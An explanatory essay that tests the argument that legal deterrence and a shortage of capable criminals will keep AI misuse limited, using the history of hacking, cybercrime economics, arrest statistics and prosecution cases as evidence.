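# Do legal penalties and a shortage of capable criminals limit AI misuse? The evidence from the history of hacking

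## What is the argument that AI misuse will stay limited?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, lists malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks as dangers of general-purpose AI. Its examples of malicious use include scams, blackmail, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse slightly more narrowly, as intentional harm by a user "against the intent of the developer". By that definition, a gang that trained its own model for fraud would not be misusing it. The wider definition is better for estimating how much harm people will do, because the gang's victims lose the same money whether or not the model's developer intended the fraud.

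People who expect the harm from AI misuse to stay manageable often compare AI with hacking. This reasoning predates today's AI systems. In Edge's *What Should We Be Worried About?* (2013), the psychologist Steven Pinker expected cyberattacks to remain a nuisance and doubted that "some teenagers in Bulgaria" could outsmart governments, universities, companies and networks of programmers for long.

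### The premises

No single author sets out the whole argument, but its parts fit together like this:

1. Few people want to do serious harm to others.
2. Fewer still are able to.
3. The law deters many of those who are able.
4. The tools that help attackers also help defenders.
5. Hacking stayed tolerable for these four reasons.
6. The same reasons hold for AI misuse, so it will stay tolerable too.

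The argument accepts that some people will misuse AI but concludes that the amount of misuse will stay limited. In a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm a16z, Marc Andreessen agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile states to do harm. He thinks society can contain the increase with existing laws and defenders' use of AI.

Premise 2 is about capable actors, meaning people with the skill, tools and time to carry out a given harmful act, whether or not they want to. Harm takes someone who is both capable and willing. Suppose one adult in a thousand is willing to do a particular harm and one in a thousand is capable of it. If the two traits are unrelated, one adult in a million has both. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that the real overlap may be even smaller. Someone able to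 release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined temperament, and so has a lot to lose and little reason to kill strangers. This supports the argument's first two premises, though Amodei does not accept its optimistic conclusion. The security specialist Bruce Schneier adds in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) that long professional training also instills a moral code.

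Deterrence, the subject of premise 3, means that people refrain from a crime because they fear punishment. Its strength depends on how certain, severe and swift the punishment is. Google DeepMind's paper distinguishes two ways in which institutions prevent serious harm. They can make it impossible, as when police intercept an attack, or undesirable, as when the threat of prison puts people off. Only the second is deterrence. Andreessen's case for the law is that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and that he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is legal. That may well be right, but it is not enough to establish premise 3, because a law does not deter people who expect never to be prosecuted.

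Much policy depends on this premise. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" with three stages: someone gains access to a dangerous capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences. Society can intervene at any stage. Punishment comes at the last stage and leaves legitimate users alone, whereas blocking a capability at the start usually blocks some good uses too. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer to intervene at the later stages when that is enough, but they expect restrictions on capabilities to become more necessary as the possible harms grow.

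Premise 4 rests on dual use, which means that the same tool or knowledge can serve both attack and defense, or both harmful and legitimate ends. A program that finds flaws in software helps both people who want to exploit them and people who want to repair them. Mark Zuckerberg makes the optimistic case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, from August 2026. He writes that if only one person had a superhuman AI for cybersecurity, that person could probably break into almost anything, but that every system gets harder to break into if everyone has one. He also expects defenders to own more computing power than criminals, and so to get more intelligence out of the same models.

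A dual-use tool can serve both attackers and defenders and still serve one side much better. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares the two sides using the offense-defense balance, a term from the study of international relations for the relative ease of attacking and of defending against attack. In terms of money, it compares the cost of an attack with the cost of protection against it. Some optimists hold that the balance rarely moves, even in technological revolutions. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal" technology, are more guarded. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that misuse risk depends on this balance and on society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. They expect AI to change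 the economy slowly because organizations are slow to reorganize, but they do not rely on that delay to limit misuse, since an attacker has no organization to change.

The argument depends heavily on premise 5, which is a claim about causes. Hacking could have stayed tolerable for a reason missing from the list, such as limited labor. A human attacker has only so many working hours, and many kinds of attack take time for each victim. If that limit is what kept hacking tolerable, the first four premises could all be true of AI misuse and the conclusion could still be false.

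### The opposing view

Critics of the argument mostly grant that few people want to do serious harm, but they deny that the ability to do it will stay scarce. Amodei's central claim is that AI breaks the link between ability and restraint, because someone who wants to do harm but lacks the discipline or training can use AI to match the skill of an expert who would never have wanted to. He worries most about biology, but he extends the reasoning to any field where causing great destruction now takes great skill. AI also lets experts who do want to cause harm attempt something larger.

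The second half of the opposing view is that AI could let each attacker do more. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), a paper on how to judge the hacking abilities of language models, describes how automation could extend attacks once limited by human labor to a large number of targets. Google DeepMind researchers make a related point about accomplices. A person who can automate the work depends less on other people. This implies, though the researchers don't say so, that fewer people have the chance to refuse or to inform the police. The researchers also give two reasons to doubt the remaining premises. First, AI may help offenders evade surveillance, which would weaken deterrence, although it may help investigators too. Second, AI changes quickly, while laws, norms and monitoring take time to adapt.

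The critics also do not accept that a calm past promises a calm future. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, Schneier (2017) imagined two trend lines, one for people's declining inclination to do harm and one for their growing power to do it, with disaster following if the lines cross. He acknowledged that earlier predictions of doom have failed, but argued that the past is a poor guide on an exponential curve. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replying to Zuckerberg in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, doubts that a world in which everybody holds such tools would settle into a balance. Even if it did, he expects that a period of serious damage could come first.

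Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection to his own side. Being able to do something terrible with AI is different from setting out to do it, and the unskilled, disturbed people whom AI would help most may lack the patience for a process that takes months. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because a rare motive "only has to materialize once". He is less pessimistic about cyberattacks, where he thinks defense has some hope of keeping up. The two camps are therefore closer on hacking than their rhetoric implies, and much of their disagreement is about how many more people will carry out attacks, how many more attacks there will be, and how much defense will improve.

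### The argument as arithmetic

A simple accounting identity puts these quantities side by side:

> yearly harm = people inclined × share able × share not deterred × attacks per person × success rate × loss per success

The identity above is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone fills in the numbers. It is adapted from a model that Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to estimate the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. Their model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. The identity splits the number of attackers into three parts because the first three premises are claims about those parts.

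The identity also helps clarify "uplift", which means how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they had before. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to measure it as performance with AI divided by performance without. An attacker who used to succeed at 5% of attempts and now succeeds at 15% has an uplift of three. For a novice who could do nothing alone, the denominator is zero and the ratio goes to infinity, which is arithmetically correct but useless for estimating damage. In the identity, that novice adds one person to the share who are able, while uplift to existing attackers appears as more attacks, more successes or richer victims.

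In an example with made-up numbers, 100,000 people are inclined to attack, and 2% of them, or 2,000, are able to. The law deters half of those, leaving 1,000 active attackers. Each makes five attacks a year, for a total of 5,000, and 10% succeed. If each of the 500 successful attacks causes a loss of $50,000, the yearly harm is $25 million.

If AI raises the share able from 2% to 20% and the attacks per person from five to 50, and nothing else changes, there are 10,000 active attackers, 500,000 attacks and 50,000 successes. The harm is $2.5 billion, a hundred times higher than before, because the two tenfold increases multiply. To cancel the rise by itself, deterrence would have to stop 99.5% of able people instead of 50%, so that only 100 of the 20,000 went ahead. If defenders also cut the success rate from 10% to 1%, deterrence would need to stop 95%. That would still be very hard for any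 police force, but the lower requirement shows why the optimists rely so heavily on premise 4.

The factors also differ in how much they can increase. In this example, harm would only double if deterrence failed completely, and a success rate of 10% can grow at most tenfold. The number of attacks per person has no such limit when software carries out the attacks.

| Factor | Starting value (illustrative) | Most it could rise | Question that tests it |
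|---|---|---|---|
| People inclined | 100,000 | Limited by population | Why were there so few damaging hackers before AI? |
| Share able | 2% | 50 times | Why was ability scarce, and has AI brought new people into hacking? |
| Share not deterred | 50% | 2 times | How often did police catch computer criminals, did the threat of punishment reduce hacking, and can the law still deter when AI does the work? |
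| Attacks per person | 5 | No fixed limit | How much more can one attacker do with AI? |
| Success rate | 10% | 10 times | Does the same AI help defenders enough to compensate? |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | Limited by what the victim can lose | Does the lesson of hacking hold for other kinds of misuse? |

Experts find some of these quantities much harder to estimate than others. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists how AI would change one type of attack, their answers varied far more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, but most of the disagreement was still about the quantities that could grow the most.

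The hundredfold figure holds only if the factors move independently, and they probably do not. Newcomers who depend on a tool for their ability may be less competent than experienced attackers and easier to deter. Suppose in the example only a quarter of the 18,000 newcomers go ahead, and 2.5% of their attacks succeed. They then cause about $281 million of harm, and the original 1,000 active attackers, now making 50 attacks each, cause $250 million. The total is about 21 times the starting figure instead of 100 times. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which sorts attackers into five tiers from low-skilled to state-level, uses a formula that suits this problem because it multiplies attack volume, success probability and harm separately for each pathway to harm, then adds the results.

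The dependence can also run the other way. If Schneier is right about professional training, people who skip it may feel less restraint than those who went through it. An easier or more destructive attack may also tempt people who had no interest before, so the number of people inclined to attack would rise along with the share who are able to. Each extra attack gives the police another chance to catch the attacker, but the attacker also learns from it. Multiplying separate estimates of these factors therefore cannot settle the matter. A test of their combined effect is whether total harm rose when attack tools became cheap and public.

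## Why were there so few damaging hackers before AI?

In the 1980s and early 1990s, very few people committed computer crimes, and those who did were fairly skilled. They wrote their own tools and met on bulletin boards, which were message services that users dialed into by telephone. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) sketch this history in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* as background to a study of how criminals use AI. They describe a few very disruptive attacks on corporate and government networks, and note that attempts worked surprisingly often. Strong defenses are therefore a poor explanation for why there were so few attackers.

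The web drew more people into hacking in the 1990s. A small elite wrote the tools, and "script kiddies", or "skids", ran them without understanding how they worked. Some script kiddies learned to hack this way.

In May 1998, seven members of L0pht, a Boston-area hacker group, testified to a US Senate committee and made the best-known claim about what elite hackers could do. One of them, who testified as Mudge, said that any of the seven could take down the Internet with 30 minutes of work, according to The Washington Post's *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened* (2015). The Federal Aviation Administration, responding to a critical report by government auditors, saw no evidence that attacks on computers had been anything but "common vandalism", as CBS News reported at the time. Both statements could be true, since the L0pht members had come to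 warn the senators and nobody tested their claim.

### From tools to services

From the 2000s, computer crime became a service industry. Attack tools were hard to use, so some people began selling help with setting them up. Sellers then found they could earn more by renting out the tool and the help together, an arrangement called cybercrime-as-a-service.

Collier, Clayton and colleagues recount in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* that Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy. Buyers still had to adapt it to each bank and find their own way to infect victims. After its source code leaked, the market for the program itself disappeared, and people who knew how to run it began charging a monthly fee to configure and maintain it. Customers with little skill could then commit this kind of theft.

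Booters, websites that sell attacks to knock other sites or players offline, brought about a similar change. Flooding a target with traffic had been a tactic of protesters and small groups with their own botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Booters sold the same attack to anyone who could pay, and many customers were video game players who wanted to disconnect an opponent.

Collier and colleagues held 11 interviews with people who ran booters, and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on upkeep: renting servers, answering customers, and finding a new host after the old one threw them out. Forum moderators often worked for nothing or for about $20 a month. People doing this kind of work learned little from it and got little respect from other hackers, and many burned out. One person wrote in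 a chat channel that they had owned a botnet, got bored and deleted it.

This is hard to quantify. Collier and colleagues describe the underground as a very small core that develops new attacks, a slightly larger group that packages and sells them, a large group of script kiddies, and still larger groups with no real technical skill who buy services and run scams. They give the groups' relative sizes but no headcounts. The 70 million posts don't help much either, since one member may write thousands and a paying customer none. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, supposes there are two million attackers, but only to show that Internet users would outnumber even that many by a thousand to one.

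"Few damaging hackers" is therefore true of the core but misleading about everyone else, because by the 2010s a great many people were committing computer crime of some kind. There are two things to explain: why the core stayed small, and why the many people outside it did so little damage per person.

### Skill, motive, jobs and money

The difficulty of hacking explains the shortage of damaging hackers well for the 1980s but poorly for the service era, because renting an attack takes almost no skill. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the skill barrier for this kind of crime at close to zero. More people joined in, as expected, but most of what they did was petty.

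The most advanced skills did stay scarce among criminals. Hughes and colleagues write that new classes of attack rarely if ever come from the criminal underground, which lacks the money and expertise for research, but from universities, security companies and governments. Booters also struggled to find competent people to manage their servers, and a service could quickly lose its customers when such a person left. They lacked people who could do the job and would accept tedium, low status and legal risk for the pay. The skill itself was common, since legitimate companies employ plenty of people who can manage a server.

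News reports probably make the skill explanation look stronger than it is. Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that victims and others have reasons to call almost every incident sophisticated, however ordinary. For example, a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the thief was highly skilled.

Criminals who could hire the skills they lacked still had to put the parts of an attack together. Ransomware locks victims' files and demands payment. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* (Garg and Dev, 2024) lists what a ransomware campaign needs: a way to send deceptive emails, the malicious program with its decryption keys, and someone to answer victims' questions. If different suppliers provide these, one unreliable supplier can ruin the campaign. Collier and colleagues add that buyers had to find those suppliers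 in markets full of swindlers. Technical lessons alone would not have solved the problem of knowing whom to trust.

Motive is harder to assess. The members of L0pht believed they could do enormous harm and had no wish to. Some criminals also set limits. One booter forbade attacks on schools, and the administrator of an online drug market expelled sellers of fentanyl. Collier and colleagues think such rules partly reflect real values but also a wish to avoid police attention, so the rules are weak evidence of conscience. The same interviews and posts show how a service can weaken restraint. Customers told themselves that their own attacks were too small to matter, while operators held the customers responsible. These anecdotes alone can't establish that few people want to do *serious* harm, but they do fit that premise. They don't support the idea that few people will do minor harm.

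The argument that legal jobs kept skilled people out of cybercrime comes mainly from Jonathan Lusthaus, an Oxford sociologist. Over seven years, Lusthaus (2025) interviewed almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals in 20 countries. Many of the criminal ventures he found worked much like ordinary online businesses, and some had offices, managers and marketing teams. In *Industry of Anonymity*, his book on this research, he concludes that cybercrime takes hold where there is more technical talent than legitimate opportunity, and where the authorities look away. His leading example is the former Soviet Union, which has a reputation for writing malicious software. By the same logic, where good programming jobs were plentiful, potential criminals would have taken those jobs instead.

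This is plausible, but if the hubs have both a shortage of good jobs and lenient policing, comparing places cannot separate the two effects. Lusthaus told the University of Oxford that he suspects better work would divert offenders, but that rigorous studies are lacking. A shortage of jobs also doesn't explain why the moderators worked for $20 a month, since almost any legal work would have paid more. Collier and colleagues compare such people to low-level drug dealers who live with their parents and hope to move up.

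The last obstacle was turning access into money. Herley points out that a stolen bank password is worth much less than the balance of the account, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them. The thief needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a way the bank cannot reverse. A mule can handle only one or two transfers before the bank notices. The supply of mules therefore limits this kind of theft far more than the supply of passwords does, which would explain why stolen logins sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

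Herley cites revenues that are small for crimes that reached so many people. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. All spammers together took in tens of millions of dollars a year, and sellers of fake antivirus software about $97 million.

Of the four explanations, this one has the best evidence for ordinary, profit-seeking crime. It is backed by figures and, unlike skill, it explains why a large number of people with rented tools still did limited damage. Skill better explains why the core group of hackers stayed small, and jobs may explain where its members lived. Motive matters most for attacks meant to destroy, which bring in no money.

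The optimists' argument rests on motive and ability and leaves out the difficulty of getting paid. Including that difficulty would strengthen their case in one way, because a novice who learns from an AI system how to break into an account still needs a money mule. But the difficulty depends on how criminals collect their money. Ransomware avoids it by making the victim pay the attacker directly, often in cryptocurrency, for files that may be worthless to anyone else. Herley treated ransomware as just one possible strategy, which worked best against people without good backups.

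### Why most people were never attacked

About two billion people used the Internet around 2010, and most of them were careless. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites a survey in which 90% of respondents reused passwords across accounts. Yet it also cites estimates that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a year. If a person's security were only as good as its weakest point, nearly everyone would have been a victim.

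Their answer is that an attacker who wants money has to make a profit on average, counting all the attempts that fail. An attack pays only if

> success rate × average gain per success > cost per target

Their fuller version also multiplies the left side by the chance that the bank or another company fails to stop the fraud. If a bank blocks nine fraudulent transfers in ten, the expected gain falls to a tenth.

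Florêncio and Herley illustrate the condition with people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of users do this, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. If these are unrelated, the attacker gets into one account for every million people tried. The method is also easy to copy, and if a hundred attackers use it, they all break into the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account holds $100, each attacker earns an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person tried. Someone who uses their dog's name is therefore fairly safe, even though it is a terrible password, as long as most other people choose something else.

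The cost per target depends on the kind of attack. In a scalable attack, such as mass spam, doubling the targets adds very little to the total cost. In a labor-intensive attack, such as a scam that requires long personal correspondence, doubling the targets doubles the cost. The following example uses made-up numbers to compare the two when each attacker spends $100.

| | Mass email | Personal approach |
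|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $0.0001 | $10 |
| Targets reached for $100 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Success rate | 0.001% | 5% |
| Gain per success | $50 | $50 |
| Expected gain per target | $0.0005 | $2.50 |
| Expected total profit | $400 | −$75 |

The personal approach succeeds 5,000 times as often but still loses money. To break even at this success rate, the attacker would need to make $200 from each victim or cut the cost per target to $2.50.

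Real figures are even more lopsided. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, cites a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, the same money would pay for one hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 people, so the spammer reached about 900,000 times as many. Personalized emails fool a larger share of recipients, but not by enough to make up for reaching so few people. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic deceptive emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalized ones fooled 72%, a 4.5-fold improvement.

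An attacker who works by hand therefore has to pick people with much more to steal than average. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull the average up. Attacking anyone else usually brings in less than the criminal's time is worth.

Most people who would be profitable victims escape because attackers cannot tell in advance who will fall for a trick and have money that can be extracted. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* gives an example in which one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts. The attacker must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among other people. For comparison, even after decades of medical research, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without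 it.

Florêncio and Herley assume that an Internet attacker's risk of arrest is negligible, yet in their model most people are still left alone. A low rate of victims is therefore no evidence that the law deters attackers, since attackers' costs alone could produce it. The model does not prove that deterrence was useless.

This protection depends on the price of labor. If software could do the $10 of work in the table for 50 cents, with the same success rate, each attempt would go from a loss of $7.50 to a profit of $2. People who had not been worth an hour of a criminal's time would become worth attacking. The profit might not last, because Herley expects mass attacks to drive down the value of stolen goods. Stolen passwords, for instance, get cheaper when there are more of them than the available mules can use. That would limit the attackers' income, but it would not undo the losses of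 people they had already robbed.

### Hidden offenders and states

This history leaves out offenders nobody noticed, who may include the most capable hackers. Collier and colleagues recruited their interviewees through booters' own websites and chat channels, which a careful criminal might avoid. Lusthaus relied on former offenders and on investigators, who know most about the cases that came to light.

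The economic evidence is less vulnerable to this objection because it starts from victims, and people tend to notice when money disappears from their bank accounts. It is much weaker for spying, because a company still has its designs after an intruder copies them and may never learn of the theft.

States are a more serious exception, because none of the four explanations of scarcity applies strongly to them. A government can train and pay skilled hackers, is unlikely to prosecute them for following orders, and doesn't need money mules if it wants secrets or sabotage. Hughes and colleagues exclude states and serious organized crime from their study, and Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who pursue one particular victim or want something other than money.

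At the L0pht hearing, the Senate committee's chairman asked about foreign governments hiring groups like L0pht, a question that the National Security Archive (2019) calls prescient given later attacks by foreign hackers. Collier and colleagues distinguish the high-volume, petty crime of the forums from rare and very harmful attacks by small specialized teams, some of which have links to state security services.

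If states did less damage than they could have, some other reason must have held them back, perhaps fear of retaliation or a preference for spying quietly. We can't infer much about how governments will use AI from the shortage of capable private criminals. A state that already employs expert hackers gains little from a tool that brings novices up to their level, but it could gain a great deal from one that lets each expert work on many more targets at once.

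## How often were computer criminals caught and punished?

Florêncio and Herley assume in their model that an Internet attacker runs almost no risk of arrest. The statistics broadly support this assumption for any single attack. The risk over a criminal career is much harder to estimate and depends heavily on where the attacker lives. It also depends on the law. Hackers in Britain and the Philippines escaped punishment because no law covered what they had done.

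### How hacking became a crime

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, broadened a law from 1984. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, was the first person a jury convicted under it. In November 1988 he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, and it disrupted an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the Internet then. Morris argued that he hadn't meant to do damage, but an appeals court ruled in 1991 that prosecutors only had to prove he meant to access the computers without authorization. He faced up to five years in prison and got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000.

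Britain had no hacking law when Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold got into Prestel, an early online service, and reached Prince Philip's mailbox. Prosecutors charged them under a forgery law, but in 1988 the House of Lords ruled that it did not apply. Parliament then passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which set maximum prison terms of six months for unauthorized access alone and five years for access with intent to commit a further crime or for tampering with a computer's contents.

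In the 1990s, the US Congress tried to make punishment harsher. It told the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidelines for federal judges, to review whether existing penalties deterred offenders and to ensure that computer fraud carried at least six months in prison (*Adequacy of Federal Sentencing Guideline Penalties for Computer Fraud and Vandalism Offenses*, 1996).

Longer sentences in one country did not help against offenders in another. In May 2000 the "Love Bug", a worm that arrived as an email titled "ILOVEYOU", spread around the world within hours. Investigators traced it to Manila within days and identified a former computer science student, Onel de Guzman. The Philippines had no law against what he had done, and prosecutors tried charges of theft and credit card fraud, then dropped them. The country passed a law that covered hacking that June, but it could not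 apply to an earlier act, so de Guzman was never punished. In an interview published 20 years later, he admitted writing the worm.

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in November 2001 and which took effect in July 2004, addresses this problem. Each country that joins must outlaw a list of computer crimes, as Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* explains. By June 2026 the convention had 82 parties, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Neither Russia nor China is among them.

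Russia pushed for a United Nations treaty instead, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It is not yet in force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed it by December 4, 2026, but only three of the necessary 40 had ratified it, and the United States had not signed. The three were Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Russia, China and North Korea have signed it. Russia planned to submit the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026 and ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

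Governments are already arguing about additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that covers extremism and "offenses involving historical content", and a Chinese draft that would criminalize intentionally spreading false information with AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand first want proof of a gap in existing law. Member states have also not agreed on how far outside groups may take part in meetings about the treaty.

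Even a treaty in force may not bring the most important offenders to trial. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, so ratification would not by itself bring a Russian hacker before an American court. Most countries where hackers live now have the kind of computer crime law whose absence was the obstacle in 2000, but prosecution is still usually blocked by a government that refuses to extradite.

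### The odds of arrest

The best-known estimate comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, which the think tank Third Way published in 2018. It divides US arrests for computer crime in 2016 by the complaints the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received that year.

The center received 298,728 complaints. Nobody had a single count of arrests, so Eoyang and colleagues added three counts together. State and local police reported 581 arrests for hacking, and the Secret Service reported 251 for cybercrime. The FBI had stopped publishing its number, so the researchers assumed it was similar to the 105 arrests of 2014 or the 49 of 2015. They put the total at 871 to 927 and the arrest rate at 0.31%. (The parts add up to between 881 and 937, which hardly changes the rate.) Only about one victim in six reports a cybercrime, so the rate for all incidents, reported or not,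 is roughly 0.05%, or one arrest for every 2,000. US police cleared 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes that year, generally by arresting and charging someone.

These figures are very rough, as Eoyang and colleagues acknowledge. One problem is that most of the arrests were for hacking, while the complaints include many kinds of online fraud. By the paper's count, at most 193,700 of the complaints described serious attempts to breach someone's systems or data. Counting only those would raise the rate to 0.48%. Identity theft, personal data breaches, ransomware and other malicious software accounted for only about 50,000 complaints. Dividing the 927 arrests by those alone gives 1.9%, which is six times the headline figure but still about a tenth of the rate for property crime.

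The count of arrests is also incomplete, because it covers only 6,849 state and local agencies and leaves out people whom foreign police arrested for attacking Americans. But not every arrest leads to a conviction. The FBI credited the complaint center's referrals with nine convictions in 2016.

The estimate's most serious weakness for judging deterrence is that it measures arrests per incident, whereas a criminal cares about the chance of arrest over months or years of crime. If someone defrauds 1,000 people and then goes to prison, the statistics record one arrest for 1,000 incidents. The arrest rate per incident can therefore be tiny even if the police eventually catch most offenders. It would also fall if each offender attacked more people while everyone's risk of prison stayed the same.

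Recent national statistics on cybercrime in the US are limited and fragmented, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and a 2022 law requires the FBI to improve them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) counted only 525 people sentenced in federal courts between 2014 and 2021 for crimes in which they had used hacking, which it defines broadly enough to include deceptive emails. The yearly number stayed between 55 and 81, with no clear trend. Complaints to the FBI passed one million in 2025, according to TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*. If arrests had stayed at their 2016 level, there would have been fewer than one per 1,000 complaints, though arrests may well have risen too.

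Germany publishes better numbers. *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, the annual report of the federal police (Bundeskriminalamt), counts 333,922 cases for 2025 and splits them by where the offender acted. Police cleared 31.4% of the 126,034 domestic cases but only 2.0% of the 207,888 cases from abroad or from an unknown place. The combined clearance rate was about 13%.

Germany has a weaker standard for "cleared" than the United States. Police need only know the identity of at least one suspect, who may never be tried. The gap between the two groups also exaggerates the effect of borders, because police group cases in which they can't locate the attacker with the foreign ones. That group therefore includes the hardest cases by definition, and some of those attackers may live in Germany. Still, the Bundeskriminalamt names legal hurdles and uncooperative foreign governments among the reasons that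 even promising leads fail to identify a suspect.

### The expected penalty

Multiplying the chance of arrest by the typical sentence gives the expected penalty, meaning the average time in prison that an attack costs the attacker. The Sentencing Commission's report supplies a usable sentence. People sentenced for fraud who had used hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web (sites that require special software and hide their operators) got an average of 36 months. With Third Way's 0.31%, the expected penalty for one reported incident is

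> 0.0031 × 1,095 days ≈ 3.4 days

This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every arrest ends in an average federal sentence. State and local police made most of the arrests in Third Way's count, and some suspects will have gone free or received probation.

Calculating a yearly figure requires the number of incidents each offender commits a year, which nobody knows. In a 2026 INTERPOL operation in Africa, police identified 65,929 victims and arrested 1,462 suspects, or about 45 victims per suspect. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the people caught may be unusual, many worked in teams, and some of their crimes may go back years. The lower half of this table assumes 45 incidents per offender per year to show how much the answer depends on whether it is measured per incident or per year.

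| What the penalty is for | Chance of arrest | Expected time in prison |
|---|---|---|
| One reported incident | 0.31% | 3.4 days |
| One incident, reported or not | 0.05% | About half a day |
| A year of crime: 45 incidents, of which one in six is reported | 2.3% | 25 days |
| A year of crime: 45 incidents, all reported | 14% | 5 months |

The popular claim that hackers face practically no risk of punishment is well supported per attack but not per person. The same data show half a day in prison per attack and a 14% chance of arrest per person each year. Someone who ran that yearly risk for five years would have a roughly even chance of arrest.

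Averages also hide the difference between offenders within reach of the police and those outside it, which is easier to see in individual cases.

### Who gets caught

On November 17, 2026, a federal judge in California sentenced Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old from Dundee, to six years in prison. He belonged to Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English-speaking hackers. Between September 2021 and April 2023, he and others sent hundreds of text messages that lured employees to fake login pages. They hacked at least a dozen companies and stole more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026). Buchanan pleaded guilty to identity theft and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Prosecutors often charge hackers under fraud law, which is much older than the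 computer crime statutes.

Spanish police had arrested Buchanan at Palma airport in June 2024. Martin (2026), in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*, reports that his four co-defendants all lived in the United States and received sentences of two to ten years. All five people charged in the case received prison sentences, and none of them lived in a country that would protect him.

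Members of ransomware crews are more scattered, and prosecutors usually catch only some of them. Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian, joined the Conti group in 2021 and helped attack at least 12 companies. Police arrested him in 2023 in Ireland, where he had temporary protection, and found a laptop near him running a hacking tool. He got a four-year sentence, according to CyberScoop's *Conti ransomware crew member sentenced to four years in prison*. Conti had attacked more than 1,000 organizations, and the State Department was offering $10 million for information about its leaders.

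The Nefilim case was similar. Artem Stryzhak, another Ukrainian, was sentenced to 70 months for attacks with the Nefilim and Hive ransomware (Waqas, 2026, *Ukrainian Nefilim and Hive Affiliate Artem Stryzhak Jailed for 70 Months*). Police had arrested him in Spain. When he pleaded guilty, his co-conspirator Volodymyr Tymoshchuk was still at large, with an $11 million reward for his capture (U.S. Department of Justice, *Ukrainian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Use Ransomware*).

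Criminals who are safe from arrest at home can still be caught when they travel. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian from St. Petersburg, helped ransomware groups attack dozens of American targets. Italian police arrested him in Rome, Italy extradited him, and a court in Indiana sentenced him to 81 months in prison, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. He would probably be free if he had stayed at home. Even when a suspect can't be arrested at home, an indictment makes it risky for him to travel to any country that cooperates with the United States.

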